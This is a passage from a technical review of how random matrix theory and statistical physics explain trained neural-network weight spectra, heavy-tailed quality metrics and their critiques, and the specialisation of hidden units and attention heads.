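A limited search for the method's name found only papers from Kanter's group, and no replications or criticism from other researchers. Most of the published results come from small images, and most measurements used three to five training runs. In a later paper from the group, *When frequency domain classification is superior to spatial*, Harel, Rosner and colleagues (2026) briefly cite the specialisation of filters, heads and units, and ask whether training could steer some components towards labels with local features and others towards labels with global ones. Their experiments examine the accuracy of networks that receive an image's frequency components instead of its pixels, and do not test the earlier measurements.

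## Random and learned parts of trained weight matrices

To measure signal and noise, Kanter's group attached new output layers to a network and ran thousands of images through it. Random matrix theory, which physicists developed to describe the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei, offers a way to look for both in the weights alone. Before training, the weights are random numbers. Training changes them, so the matrix of weights between two layers is a sum,

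$$W = W_0 + \Delta W ,$$

of initial noise $W_0$ and a learned change $\Delta W$. The noise is a form of quenched disorder. Anyone who downloads a trained network usually receives only the sum. The theory predicts what $W_0$ would look like on its own, and researchers attribute deviations from this prediction to learning.

### The singular values of a random matrix

A matrix with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, where $m\le n$, is a sum of $m$ simple patterns:

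$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nu_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}.$$

Pattern $k$ responds to inputs along one direction, $v_k$, and produces an output along another, $u_k$. The singular value $\nu_k\ge0$ is its amplification factor. The $v_k$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the $u_k$, so setting one singular value to zero removes its pattern without changing the others.

If the weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the singular values of a large matrix lie between $\nu_-=\sigma(\sqrt n-\sqrt m)$ and $\nu_+=\sigma(\sqrt n+\sqrt m)$. Their density is the Marchenko-Pastur distribution,

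$$P(\nu)=\frac{\sqrt{(\nu_+^2-\nu^2)(\nu^2-\nu_-^2)}}{\pi m\sigma^2\,\nu}.$$

A common initialisation gives the weights of a 512 × 512 matrix a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.044. The singular values then run from 0 to 2, and their density has the shape of a quarter circle. This range is called the bulk, and a singular value outside it is an outlier.

### When a learned pattern leaves the bulk

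Suppose that training adds a single pattern $\theta\,uv^{\top}$, where $u$ and $v$ have length 1 and $\theta$ is the pattern's strength. A weak pattern has no visible effect on the largest singular value. An outlier appears only if

$$\theta>\sigma\,(nm)^{1/4},\qquad\text{and its position is then}\qquad \nu=\frac{\sqrt{(\theta^2+n\sigma^2)(\theta^2+m\sigma^2)}}{\theta}.$$

For the 512 × 512 matrix, the threshold is 1 and the position simplifies to $\theta+1/\theta$.

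| Strength of the pattern | Typical share in one weight | Largest singular value | Overlap of its input direction with $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0018 | 2.00 (edge of the bulk) | about 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.0029 | 2.17 | 0.75 |
| 3.0 | 0.0059 | 3.33 | 0.94 |

At a strength of 1.5, the pattern contributes one-fifteenth as much as the noise to a typical weight, but it still produces an outlier because it affects all 262,144 weights in a coordinated way. However, the outlier's direction only partly matches the pattern's.

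A pattern below the threshold can still have a strong effect, even though it is hard to find. Someone who knew $u$ and $v$ could compute $u^{\top}Wv$, which equals $\theta$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.044 over draws of the initial weights. At a strength of 0.9, the signal-to-noise ratio is 20. Without knowing the directions, one has to search all of them, and the noise alone contains directions with an amplification of almost 2. The later layers of a network do not need this search, because they train together with the pattern.

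The formula assumes that the pattern is unrelated to the noise. Training does not guarantee this, since the initial weights influence every update.

### What remains random in image classifiers

In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022), Thamm, Staats and Rosenow compared trained image classifiers with the random baseline. Their main example has three hidden layers of 512 units and labels about 55 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. After training, most singular values in its second hidden layer still followed a Marchenko-Pastur curve with slightly adjusted parameters, but a few larger ones lay outside it.

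They also examined the gaps between neighbouring singular values. In a random matrix these values repel one another, and a gap of $s$ times the average has the probability density

$$P(s)=\frac{\pi s}{2}\,e^{-\pi s^2/4}.$$

In a random matrix, fewer than 1 per cent of the gaps between neighbouring singular values should be smaller than a tenth of the average gap, compared with 9.5 per cent if the values were scattered independently. The tested layers included some from AlexNet and VGG-19, two large networks trained on ImageNet, and none deviated significantly from this prediction. The directions $v_k$ also looked random, except those with the largest singular values.

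Such agreement is weak evidence that the bulk contains nothing learned. The gap formula holds for a very wide class of matrices, which is why it needs no fitted parameters. Thamm and colleagues point out that if a network learned a perfect copy of a teacher network with random weights, the copy would pass every test of randomness.

Removing the bulk tests more directly whether it stores information. In *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022), the same three physicists set singular values to zero, starting with the smallest. In one convolutional layer, they could remove about 90 per cent of them before accuracy on the training images dropped sharply. When the network had memorised random labels, the drop came at about 30 per cent. Information about the memorised labels was stored in intermediate singular values whose directions looked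 random, so part of the spectrum can pass the randomness test and still store information.

This separation makes it possible to remove noise from a trained network. In networks trained with 40 per cent of the labels shuffled, removing about 90 per cent of the singular values raised test accuracy by up to 2.5 per cent. Staats and colleagues also shrank the outliers to undo the upward shift from $\theta$ to $\theta+1/\theta$, and the combined procedure raised accuracy by up to 6 per cent. The correction formula in their preprint lacks a factor of 1/2 under the outer square root. The method did not help networks trained far beyond the point where they fit every example, and it did not improve VGG-19's accuracy on its test images.

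Thamm and colleagues also produced a case in which the tests of randomness did not detect an important learned change. They rescaled a network's output so that tiny weight changes were enough to fit the training data, a regime called lazy learning. The second hidden layer then looked random in every test, but restoring its initial weights lowered test accuracy from 50.4 to 42.3 per cent. The learned change was too small to show in $W$. When they subtracted the initial weights and analysed only the difference, $\Delta W$, they found that the directions associated with its largest singular values were not random.

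### Small singular values in transformers

Language models differ from these image classifiers at the lower end of the spectrum. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, analysed BERT, Pythia and Llama, three transformers with published weights. In an attention head, the query and key matrices determine which positions in a text are combined, and the value matrix determines what is taken from them. The query, key and value matrices had clear outliers at the upper end in all three models. The matrix that processes the heads' combined output stayed close to the random prediction.

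The directions of the outliers matched the directions in which the layer's inputs varied most, while directions from the bulk overlapped with them much less. This match with the data supports the interpretation that outliers are learned features, and the spectrum alone cannot provide such evidence.

In the feedforward layers of BERT and Pythia, outliers also appeared below the bulk. One dimension of these matrices is four times the other, so the random singular values run from 0.5 to 1.5 times $\sigma\sqrt n$. Training can therefore push a singular value below the lower edge, making the layer less sensitive to one direction than a random matrix would be. A square matrix cannot have outliers below the bulk because its bulk already extends to zero.

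To test whether the small values matter, Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of Pythia's matrices into ten equal groups and removed one group at a time. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage everywhere. But in the feedforward matrices, removing the smallest tenth harmed text prediction more than removing groups from the middle.

The order of removal and fine-tuning (further training) also mattered. When they removed the smallest tenth from BERT and then fine-tuned it to answer yes-or-no questions, accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs. Accuracy fell sharply when they fine-tuned it before the removal. They suggest that compressing a language model could likewise erase its alignment training, but they did not test this.

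### Heavy tails as a measure of quality

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney interpret the spectrum differently. They argue that in large, well-trained networks the learned part is too strong and too widely spread for a picture of a random bulk with a few outliers. They study the eigenvalues of $W^{\top}W$, which are the squared singular values $\lambda=\nu^2$, and fit a power law to the largest ones:

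$$\rho(\lambda)\propto\lambda^{-\alpha}.$$

A small exponent $\alpha$ means a heavy tail. At $\alpha=2$, eigenvalues above 10,000 are ten times rarer than those above 1,000, and at $\alpha=4$ they are a thousand times rarer. The Marchenko-Pastur distribution has no such tail, since it ends at a sharp edge.

*Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019) describes a progression from a random-like spectrum through a bulk with spikes to a heavy tail, and finally to a collapse of the matrix's rank. Reducing the batch size from 500 examples to 2 moved a small network from the random-like to the heavy-tailed stage, and accuracy on new images rose along the way. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) fits power laws to the spectra of nearly 10,000 matrices from more than 50 network designs and finds exponents between 2 and 4 for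 70 to 80 per cent of them.

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, tested on hundreds of published models the claim that these exponents can be used to judge a model's quality without its training or test data. Their main measure, the weighted exponent, is the average over layers of $\alpha\log\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the layer's largest eigenvalue. In a series of 19 ResNets, a family of image classifiers, it accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in test error, compared with 74 per cent for $\log\lambda_{\max}$ alone. In the VGG and DenseNet families, $\log\lambda_{\max}$ did slightly better. Many of these comparisons are too easy to distinguish between the theories. For example, every measure they tried ranked the four DenseNets perfectly, but almost any quantity that changes steadily with a network's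 size would do the same.

The weighted exponent ranked two language models in the wrong order. OpenAI's first GPT has the same design as GPT-2 small but learned from poorer data. Its weighted exponent was nevertheless 7.0, against 9.6 for GPT-2 small, where lower should be better. Martin and colleagues attribute this to abnormally small values of $\lambda_{\max}$ in the first GPT. They rely on the plain exponent in such cases, because many of the first GPT's plain exponents are unusually large. They may be right, but the user then has to know which measure to trust before knowing which model is better.

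*SETOL* (2025), short for "semi-empirical theory of learning", gives a derivation from statistical mechanics. It treats each layer separately as a student learning from a teacher, with the trained weight matrix as the teacher. The layer's quality is then an average over students that resemble the teacher. The calculation takes the annealed average at high temperature, where that average is easier to justify, and then applies a step from renormalisation, which replaces a detailed system with a simpler one that behaves the same at large scale. The theory identifies $\alpha=2$ as the boundary between ideal generalisation and overfitting.

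The theory is semi-empirical because it starts from the measured spectrum, so it does not explain why training produces a heavy tail. It also assumes that the components responsible for generalisation lie in the tail. Its developers report supporting experiments, but the results on small singular values in transformers show that the assumption cannot hold for every layer.

### Checks and failures

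Thamm and colleagues questioned whether the tails are power laws. Their statistical tests rejected a pure power law in six of eight layers, in one case because a power law with an exponential cut-off fitted better. They consider the fitted exponent useful for describing a spectrum's shape, but not a genuine property of the tail. A matrix's aspect ratio also biases the estimated exponent. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, correct for this by sampling smaller matrices with the same aspect ratio from every layer.

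Papers differ on the range of good exponents. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives it as 2 to 4, while *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) puts the upper limit at 5 or 6, so a layer with an exponent of 5 would count as under-trained in the first paper but healthy in the second.

The exponent's predictive power also depends on which models are compared. In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) found that measures of the tail's shape worked among networks of equal depth but could fail when networks of different depths were pooled. Measures of the weights' size showed the opposite pattern. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026), a substitute for a standard normalisation step lowered the exponents of language models at every size tested but slowed learning when training data were plentiful.

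Simple statistics of the weights can also predict accuracy without heavy-tail theory. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) used them to account for more than 98 per cent of the variation in accuracy within a collection of 120,000 small networks. Unlike the exponent, however, this method must first be trained on networks of known accuracy.

The most severe test comes from Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*. They first show that in a network with two weight matrices and ReLU units, multiplying the first matrix by 10 and dividing the second by 10 changes no output. If the matrices have exponents of 4 and 3, however, this rescaling shifts the weighted exponent by 1, using base-10 logarithms. Rescaling does not change the plain exponent, so they tested it by experiment.

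Researchers replaced single layers of trained networks with random weights, then measured the network's accuracy and the layer's exponent. The rank correlation between the two was 0.006 for a ResNet, −0.04 for a vision transformer and −0.13 for the large version of GPT-2, where a useful measure would give a value near −1. Many replacement layers with good exponents reduced the ResNet's accuracy to chance, while many with bad exponents barely reduced the vision transformer's accuracy. These results rule out the exponent as a general measure of a layer's contribution. The exponent could still correlate with accuracy across complete, normally trained networks, since the replacement layers were not produced by training.

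In another experiment, the researchers held the exponents of small networks at 2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20 throughout training. All three groups recognised handwritten digits with roughly 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 97 per cent after normal training. The exponent after training also depended on the exponent at the start, so the usual range may partly reflect the usual initialisation.

Work supporting heavy tails also continues. In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, including Mahoney (2026), used Bayesian statistics to derive a different measure, which compares the arithmetic and geometric means of the last layer's eigenvalues. Its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.71 for image classifiers, −0.66 for Pythia models and −0.77 for Qwen3.5 models. The two language-model families had only six members each, too few for these correlations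 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, which requires a magnitude of at least 0.89. The measure failed for vision transformers and for networks that used dropout before the last layer. Using it to track image classifiers during training still requires test data, because Wilson and colleagues had to set one parameter using the moment of lowest test error.

The evidence supports using exponents as a warning sign among similar models with similar training, but not using them to rank unfamiliar models.

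### An exact theory of one attention layer

Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, derive a trained spectrum from the training problem itself. Their model is one attention head that uses the same weights for queries and keys. It learns from random Gaussian inputs, and a target matrix $S_0$ determines the correct outputs. They let the input dimension $d$ go to infinity, with a number of training sequences proportional to $d^2$. At the minimum of the loss, the learned matrix has the same spectrum as

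$$\eta\,\big[\,S_0+\delta Z-\epsilon I\,\big]_+ .$$

Here $Z$ is a symmetric random matrix whose eigenvalues lie between −2 and 2, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The noise level $\delta$ reflects the limited number of examples. The cut-off $\epsilon$ comes from the penalty on large weights, and $\eta$ is an overall scale. The brackets set negative eigenvalues to zero.

A target feature of strength $s$ separates from the bulk when $s>\delta$, as in the example with the 512 × 512 matrix. If the target has three features with strengths 3, 1.5 and 0.8, only the first is visible at $\delta=2$. More data reduces the noise, so two are visible at $\delta=1$ and all three at $\delta=0.5$. Boncoraglio and colleagues show that the test error splits into corresponding parts, including one from noise in the bulk and one from features that have not yet separated from it.

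In this theory, the bulk comes from chance features of the training set and retains nothing of the initial weights, unlike the bulk Thamm and colleagues describe. A real network whose training stops early may contain both kinds of noise, and the spectrum alone is not enough to tell them apart.

In this theory, heavy tails also depend on the task as much as on the training. If the strengths of the target's features follow a power law, the learned spectrum develops a heavy tail as the network recovers more of them, whereas if the target has only a few features, a well-trained layer has a few outliers and no heavy tail. This would explain why tail exponents can track quality among models that learn the same task but can be unreliable when the tasks or designs differ.

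The results are exact in the physicists' sense. Boncoraglio and colleagues sketch a proof but do not give a full one, and their treatment of isolated outliers and power-law targets relies on a further conjecture. Simulations with 100 to 400 dimensions agreed closely with the formulas. The model has a single layer and agrees with real transformers only qualitatively.

### Discarding the noise

In the single attention layer, the bulk only adds error, so removing it should help. In a deep network, however, later layers can come to depend on the noise. Staats and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with a network whose first two layers kept their random initial weights while the rest trained. Removing 80 per cent of the sum of those two layers' singular values lowered the network's accuracy from 46 per cent to chance. The same operation on a fully trained network lowered its accuracy only from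 53.5 to 50 per cent.

The trained network also depends on the particular random numbers in its initial weights. When Mason-Williams and colleagues reset the third layer of a trained digit classifier to its initial weights, accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points, compared with 86.6 points when they replaced the layer with new weights drawn from the same distribution. Both sets of weights are random, and random matrix theory predicts the same spectrum for them, but the rest of the network had adapted to the initial set, much as the spins of a magnet settle into a state that suits one particular set of frozen couplings.

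The problem is milder in large language models. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026), removing the outliers from attention matrices could make performance collapse, but removing parts of the bulk still lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 6 to 13 points. In small simulated networks, *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026) found outliers that left the bulk early in training and disappeared into it again as the bulk widened.

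Large outliers are therefore good candidates for learned structure, but the remainder cannot be assumed to contain only noise. If the initial weights are available, subtracting them reveals changes that are hidden in the full matrix. Otherwise, the only safe check is to remove the supposed noise and measure the network's performance on every task that matters, after any fine-tuning. As with pruning by label clusters, a small loss of accuracy shows only that the network can do without the discarded part, not that the part contained no information.

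## How identical units come to specialise

Random initial weights leave noise in a trained network's weight matrices, but they are also the only thing that distinguishes a layer's units from one another before training, since all the units receive the same inputs and follow the same rules. After training, the units do different parts of the task. In one vision transformer that Kanter's group studied, 74 of 100 image labels belonged mainly to one of four attention heads, which the group called spontaneous symmetry breaking. In physics, that term has precise conditions, which are easiest to see in a magnet.

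### Symmetry breaking in a ferromagnet

An Ising ferromagnet consists of spins that each point up or down, with couplings that are all positive and rules that favour neither direction. If all spins interact equally, the magnetisation satisfies $m=\tanh(m/T)$, whose only solution above $T=1$ is $m=0$. Below $T=1$, two more solutions appear, which are $m=\pm0.525$ at $T=0.9$, and a large magnet settles into one of them. Spontaneous symmetry breaking occurs when a system settles into one of several equivalent states even though its rules favour none of them.

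As the temperature falls below 1, the order parameter $m$ grows continuously from zero, so the transition is second-order. In a first-order transition, an order parameter jumps.

A magnetic field $h$ breaks the symmetry explicitly, because it gives one direction a lower energy than the other. The equation becomes $m=\tanh((m+h)/T)$. A field of 0.001 produces a magnetisation of 0.002 at $T=1.5$ and 0.529 at $T=0.9$. Halving the field halves the magnetisation at $T=1.5$ but hardly changes it at $T=0.9$. Below the transition, the field sets only the direction of the magnetisation, and the couplings between the spins determine its size.

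### Why identical units stay identical

A network with one layer of $K$ hidden units computes $f(x)=\sum_k v_k\,g(w_k\cdot x)$, where $w_k$ contains the incoming weights of unit $k$, $v_k$ is its outgoing weight and $g$ is the activation function. Swapping two units along with all their weights leaves $f$ unchanged because it only reorders the sum. This property is called permutation symmetry. Ten units have $10!$, or 3,628,800, equivalent arrangements. Attention heads have the same symmetry if the layer adds their outputs.

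Gradient descent cannot break this symmetry on its own. Take two units that square their summed input, so that $f=(w_1\cdot x)^2+(w_2\cdot x)^2$, and let the target be $y=x_1^2+x_2^2$ for normally distributed inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$. To reduce the loss $\frac12(f-y)^2$, each unit changes in proportion to

$$(y-f)\,2(w_k\cdot x)\,x .$$

If $w_1=w_2$, the two changes are equal for every input, so the units remain identical however long training lasts. Random batches do not make them differ, because both units receive the same batch. The lowest average loss such a pair can reach is 1.33, for example with $w_1=w_2=(0.82,\,0)$.

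Now let the second components differ slightly, as in $(0.82,\,\epsilon)$ and $(0.82,\,-\epsilon)$. Averaging over inputs gives $d\epsilon/dt=\frac{16}{3}\epsilon$, so the difference grows exponentially, by a factor of about 200 per unit of training time. The weights end at $(0.71,\,0.71)$ and $(0.71,\,-0.71)$, where the loss is zero. A starting difference a thousand times smaller delays this by only 1.3 units of time.

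The two units have separated, but neither computes either term of the target. Any two perpendicular weight vectors of length 1 give the same function, so the data do not determine which pair is right.

### Committee machines, teachers and students

The first network in which physicists studied specialisation was the committee machine, whose output is the majority vote of $K$ perceptrons with the same input:

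$$\sigma=\operatorname{sign}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\operatorname{sign}(w_k\cdot x)\right].$$

Training corrects only the vote. As Kinzel points out, no member learns whether its own opinion was right.

In the teacher-student setting, a teacher network with fixed weights labels random inputs, and a student network trains on these examples without access to the teacher's weights. Since the right answer is known, the theory can measure how closely each student unit matches each teacher unit. If student and teacher have weight vectors $w_j$ and $B_k$ with $N$ components, the order parameters are

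$$R_{jk}=\frac1N\,w_j\cdot B_k,\qquad Q_{jk}=\frac1N\,w_j\cdot w_k .$$

With three units on each side, there are nine overlaps $R_{jk}$ between student and teacher units and six among the student's own units. These 15 numbers replace all the weights. The student is unspecialised if all nine $R_{jk}$ are equal, and specialised if each of its units overlaps more with one teacher unit than with the others.

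An unspecialised student can still learn a good deal. Suppose the teacher is a committee of three perpendicular weight vectors, and all three student units point in the average direction of those vectors. Each student unit then has an overlap of 0.58 with every teacher unit, and the student's vote disagrees with the teacher's on 16 per cent of new inputs. The student can do better only if its units separate. Only a small share of the possible weight settings match individual teacher units, so specialisation lowers the entropy. It also reduces errors on the training set, and this benefit grows with the number of examples until it outweighs the loss of entropy.

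The single perceptron shows why such a change can be abrupt. Let all weights of student and teacher be +1 or −1, and let $R$ be their overlap. At high temperature the free energy per weight is

$$\frac fT=\frac{\alpha}{\pi T}\arccos R-S(R),$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of examples per weight, $\frac1\pi\arccos R$ is the probability that student and teacher disagree on a new input, and $S(R)$ is the entropy of all students with overlap $R$. When $\alpha/T$ reaches 1.69, a mediocre state with $R=0.58$ and the perfect state with $R=1$ have equal free energy, and the equilibrium value of $R$ jumps from one to the other. The mediocre state remains a local minimum up to $\alpha/T=2.08$, so training can be stuck there even though the examples suffice for a perfect solution.

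A similar delay occurs over training time. Kinzel describes a student network that learns from a teacher network, using one new example per step. Each has three smooth hidden units. The error falls quickly, hardly changes for a long period and then drops again. During this plateau, the 15 order parameters stay near a point that attracts them from almost every direction but weakly repels them along one or a few, as in the example with squared units.

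### Students larger than their teachers

If the student has more units than the task requires, some of them remain unaligned. Kinzel reports a case in which the student is a committee of three and the teacher is a single perceptron, again with weights of +1 or −1 and at high temperature. With few examples, all three members have the same overlap with the teacher. As the number of examples increases, one member jumps to an overlap of 1 at a first threshold. At a second threshold, the committee reproduces the teacher's output perfectly, with two members at an overlap of 1 and the third at 0. Two votes decide the majority, so the third member can point in any direction, and entropy favours directions unrelated to the teacher because there are far more of them.

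Thériault, Tosello and Tantari (2024), in *Modeling Structured Data Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines in the Teacher-Student Setting*, found the same division for any finite number of hidden units. A restricted Boltzmann machine has couplings only between a visible layer, which holds the data, and a hidden layer. The weights of each hidden unit form a pattern, and the student has to recover the teacher's patterns from examples that the teacher generates. If these patterns are uncorrelated, learning begins at

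$$\frac MN=(T^*T)^2 ,$$

where $M$ is the number of examples, $N$ the number of visible units, and $T^*$ and $T$ the temperatures of teacher and student. At $T^*=T=0.83$, the threshold is 0.48, or about 250 examples for 512 visible units. It does not depend on the number of hidden units in either network.

Above the threshold, when a student has four hidden units and its teacher has three, three of the student's units each learn a different teacher pattern, and the fourth settles on a pattern that has no overlap with any of the teacher's. The equations also have solutions in which two student units share one teacher pattern, but their free energy is less favourable. In low-temperature simulations with two-valued weights, students that started from random weights always reached the one-to-one solution. With real-valued weights, they usually reached it but sometimes stayed near a shared solution.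 When the teacher's patterns are correlated, the student learns in stages. Thériault's *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* reports that the student represents these patterns in increasing detail as the number of examples grows.

The same researchers also tested whether initial weights influence which units align. They trained a student with eight units on a teacher with four, selected the four student units that ended with the longest weight vectors, reset them to their initial weights and trained them alone. At first, these four units learned faster than four with new random weights.

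### Specialisation in wide and deep networks

Modern networks have many more than a few hidden units. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to layers whose width is proportional to the number of inputs $d$. The number of examples $n$ is proportional to $d^2$, and therefore comparable to the number of weights. The teacher has random weights and the same architecture as the student. The student's predictions are averages over all weight settings, each weighted by its probability given the examples, which gives the lowest average error any method could achieve.

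With one hidden layer and few examples, the student learns the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function without matching any hidden unit. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase, because the error is the same whether the teacher's hidden weights are normally distributed or each +1 or −1. The tanh function has no quadratic part, so in tanh networks more data does not reduce the error until specialisation begins.

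The order parameter for specialisation is the overlap between student and teacher units that have the same outgoing weight $v$. Units with larger outgoing weights affect the output more, so they have a higher signal-to-noise ratio and align first. In one example, the outgoing weights are ±1.34 for half of the units and ±0.45 for the other half. The stronger half aligns at one threshold, and the weaker half follows at about $n=5d^2$ in the tanh network. The units specialise together if their outgoing weights are all equal, whereas the theory predicts an infinite sequence of transitions if the weights take a continuous range of values.

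In networks with two hidden layers, the first layer specialises before the second because, in the equations, the second layer's overlap can be nonzero only if the first layer's is. For tanh units, the second layer begins to align near $n=2.8d^2$. That is 112,000 examples for the simulated network, which had 200 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and about 30,000 weights. The simulations agreed closely with the theory, but they started from the teacher's own weights.

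Training from random starts can fail to reach a specialised solution even when there is enough data for specialisation. In networks with one hidden layer and outgoing weights that take only a few values, both a sampling method and Adam (a widely used variant of gradient descent) quickly settled into an unspecialised solution, and the time they needed to leave it grew exponentially with $d$. Tests with normally distributed outgoing weights were inconclusive. A larger student lowered the error but did not solve the problem. For a teacher with 100 hidden ReLU units, a student of the same size became stuck at twice the error of the universal phase. A student with 500 units reached about 1.2 times the universal-phase error, the value expected from averaging five independent unspecialised solutions.

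Barbier and colleagues believe that their formulas are exact for some activation functions but cannot say whether they are exact for the two-layer tanh network. They also tested a network with one hidden layer on handwritten digits from MNIST, and the predictions held except when there were few examples. The inputs were realistic, but a random teacher supplied the labels, so the test doesn't show whether the predictions hold for a realistic task.

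### Attention heads that differ and heads that specialise

Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, analysed a task for which attention is well suited. Each input is a sequence of $L$ vectors, or tokens, with $D$ components. All of them are random noise, but one also contains a weak signal, and the network has to return that token. It has $H$ heads, each with a single trainable vector $k_h$. Head $h$ gives token $x_\ell$ the weight

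$$a_{h\ell}=\frac{e^{\,k_h\cdot x_\ell/\sqrt D}}{\sum_{j=1}^{L}e^{\,k_h\cdot x_j/\sqrt D}} .$$

This softmax function turns each token's score, its overlap with $k_h$, into a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each head outputs the weighted sum of the tokens, and the network's output is the average over the heads.

In the simplest version, the signal has two parts. One always points in the same direction, and the other points along a second direction with a sign chosen at random for each sequence. A single head can detect the constant part, but if it also responds to the positive sign of the second part, it gives low scores to signals with the negative sign. With two heads, each can detect one sign. As the number of training sequences $N$ grows in proportion to $D$, the theory predicts three phases.

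| Phase | Overlap of the heads with the constant direction | Overlap with the flipping direction | Distance between the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | equal | zero | zero |
| Different but unspecialised | equal | zero | positive |
| Specialised | equal | opposite signs | positive |

The middle phase occurs only when the penalty on large weights is small. In this phase, the heads differ because they fit chance patterns in the training set, which does not help them find the flipping signal. With a larger penalty, the network passes directly from the symmetric phase to the specialised one. This transition is second-order, so the overlaps with the flipping direction grow continuously from zero.

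If the signal has several independent directions of different strengths, the heads learn them in order from strongest to weakest, each at its own value of $N/D$. Networks with $D$ between 2,000 and 6,000, trained from random weights, matched the predicted errors and overlaps. The derivation assumes replica symmetry, which Catteau and colleagues consider least certain when the penalty is small.

They also connect the amount of data to the training time. For the first feature to emerge, the critical $N/D$ divided by the strength of the penalty approaches $1/C$ when the penalty is large. Here $C$ measures how steeply the loss curves downwards, at zero weights, in the direction of that feature. In training without a penalty and with new examples at every step, the time to specialise is approximately

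$$\tau\approx\frac1C\,\log\frac{\sqrt D}{\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is the typical size of the initial weights. The formula holds for large $D$ and small $\eta$. At $D=2{,}000$, reducing the initial weights from 0.01 to 0.0001 would lengthen the wait by about 55 per cent.

Catteau and colleagues tested the idea on a language model by training BERT-Small, a small transformer that fills in missing words, from scratch on text collections of different sizes. On separate sentences with known grammar, they measured how often the best head attended from a word to its grammatical parent, such as from an object to its verb, or in the reverse direction. This rate rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes, and the prediction errors changed abruptly in the same range.

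This is the most direct evidence in a trained transformer that specialisation depends on the amount of data, but it agrees with the theory only qualitatively. The theory did not predict the dataset size at which the grammatical heads appeared. The score also measures only the best head, so it cannot show whether the heads went from a symmetric state to a specialised one.

### How a copying head appears

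A copying head attends to the token just before the current one. It forms the first half of an induction head, the mechanism language models use to continue repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text, the model predicts "B" after a new "A". Induction heads appear abruptly during the training of large language models. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) calculated how much data the copying head requires.

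The network has one layer and one head, and it has to output the preceding token at every position of a random sequence. Two order parameters measure how much attention is spread evenly over the whole sequence and how much goes to the preceding token. For a network with softmax, the theory gives two competing minima, one close to even attention and one close to copying. The copying minimum becomes deeper at about 300 training sequences, and the network jumps to it in a first-order transition. For long sequences, this threshold grows as $L\ln^2L$, where $L$ is the sequence length.

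Linear attention, a simplified version without softmax, progresses differently on the same task. At first it does not use the context. As the data increase, it goes through a second-order transition to even attention, then gradually changes to the copying pattern. Small networks trained with Adam reproduced both progressions, including the jump near 300 sequences and its dependence on the sequence length and the number of possible tokens.

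Lavie and colleagues conclude that in softmax networks there is no measurable sign that copying is about to begin. Their conclusion applies to a one-layer network with strong regularisation, at equilibrium for a given amount of data, and they did not test it on language models. The case also shows that a capability can emerge abruptly without any symmetry between units, since the network has only one head and therefore no others to swap it with.

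### Random starts, finite networks and trivial differences

The units' different random initial weights resemble the weak field on a magnet, although they arguably break the symmetry explicitly. In the formula of Catteau and colleagues, much smaller initial weights delay specialisation somewhat, but the data and the loss determine how far it goes. The experiment with eight student units suggests that initial weights can influence which unit takes which role, so repeating the training with new random numbers should redistribute the roles.

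The objection has more force in other cases. Barbier and colleagues note that in extremely wide networks the hidden weights may hardly move from their initial values, so any differences between units come mostly from the random start. Fixed outgoing weights of different strengths also make units unequal by design, so that only units with equal strengths are interchangeable. In attention heads, rotating the query and key matrices together normally leaves the output unchanged. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, deliberately broke this symmetry by adding random biases that training could not alter. The symmetry breaking is explicit because the added biases determine the preferred direction. In a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the change substantially improved some training methods.

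A finite network also does not have a sharp transition. Kinzel shows this for a method that searches for the direction separating two overlapping clouds of data points. In theory, the overlap between the direction it finds and the true one is exactly zero up to a critical number of points, but in simulations with 1,000 dimensions it rises smoothly. A steep curve at one size is therefore weak evidence for a phase transition. A curve that becomes steeper as the network grows, with the ratio of data to size held fixed, would be stronger evidence. The published experiments with BERT-Small do not include this comparison. Their results vary more between runs near the point where the grammatical heads appear, as expected near a second-order transition, but any steep curve whose position shifts slightly between runs would produce the same effect.

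When "symmetry breaking" is used as a label for a trained network, it often means only that the units differ. In the theories, the term means more, because their order parameters separate useful differences from useless ones. Two heads that fit different chance patterns in the training set differ without being specialised, and so do the two squared units that fit their target perfectly without matching its terms. The theories also predict the amount of data at which specialisation begins, which units or features come first, and whether the change is gradual or sudden. For example, they predict the contrast between softmax and linear attention, which nobody would expect just from observing that a head has acquired a function.

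Such predictions have so far been quantitatively accurate only on artificial tasks. In a vision transformer trained on one fixed dataset, the division of image labels among the heads shows only that the heads differ. Training the same network on growing fractions of the images would show whether the division appears at a definite amount of data, and whether accuracy improves at the same point.

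## When units working together do more than each alone

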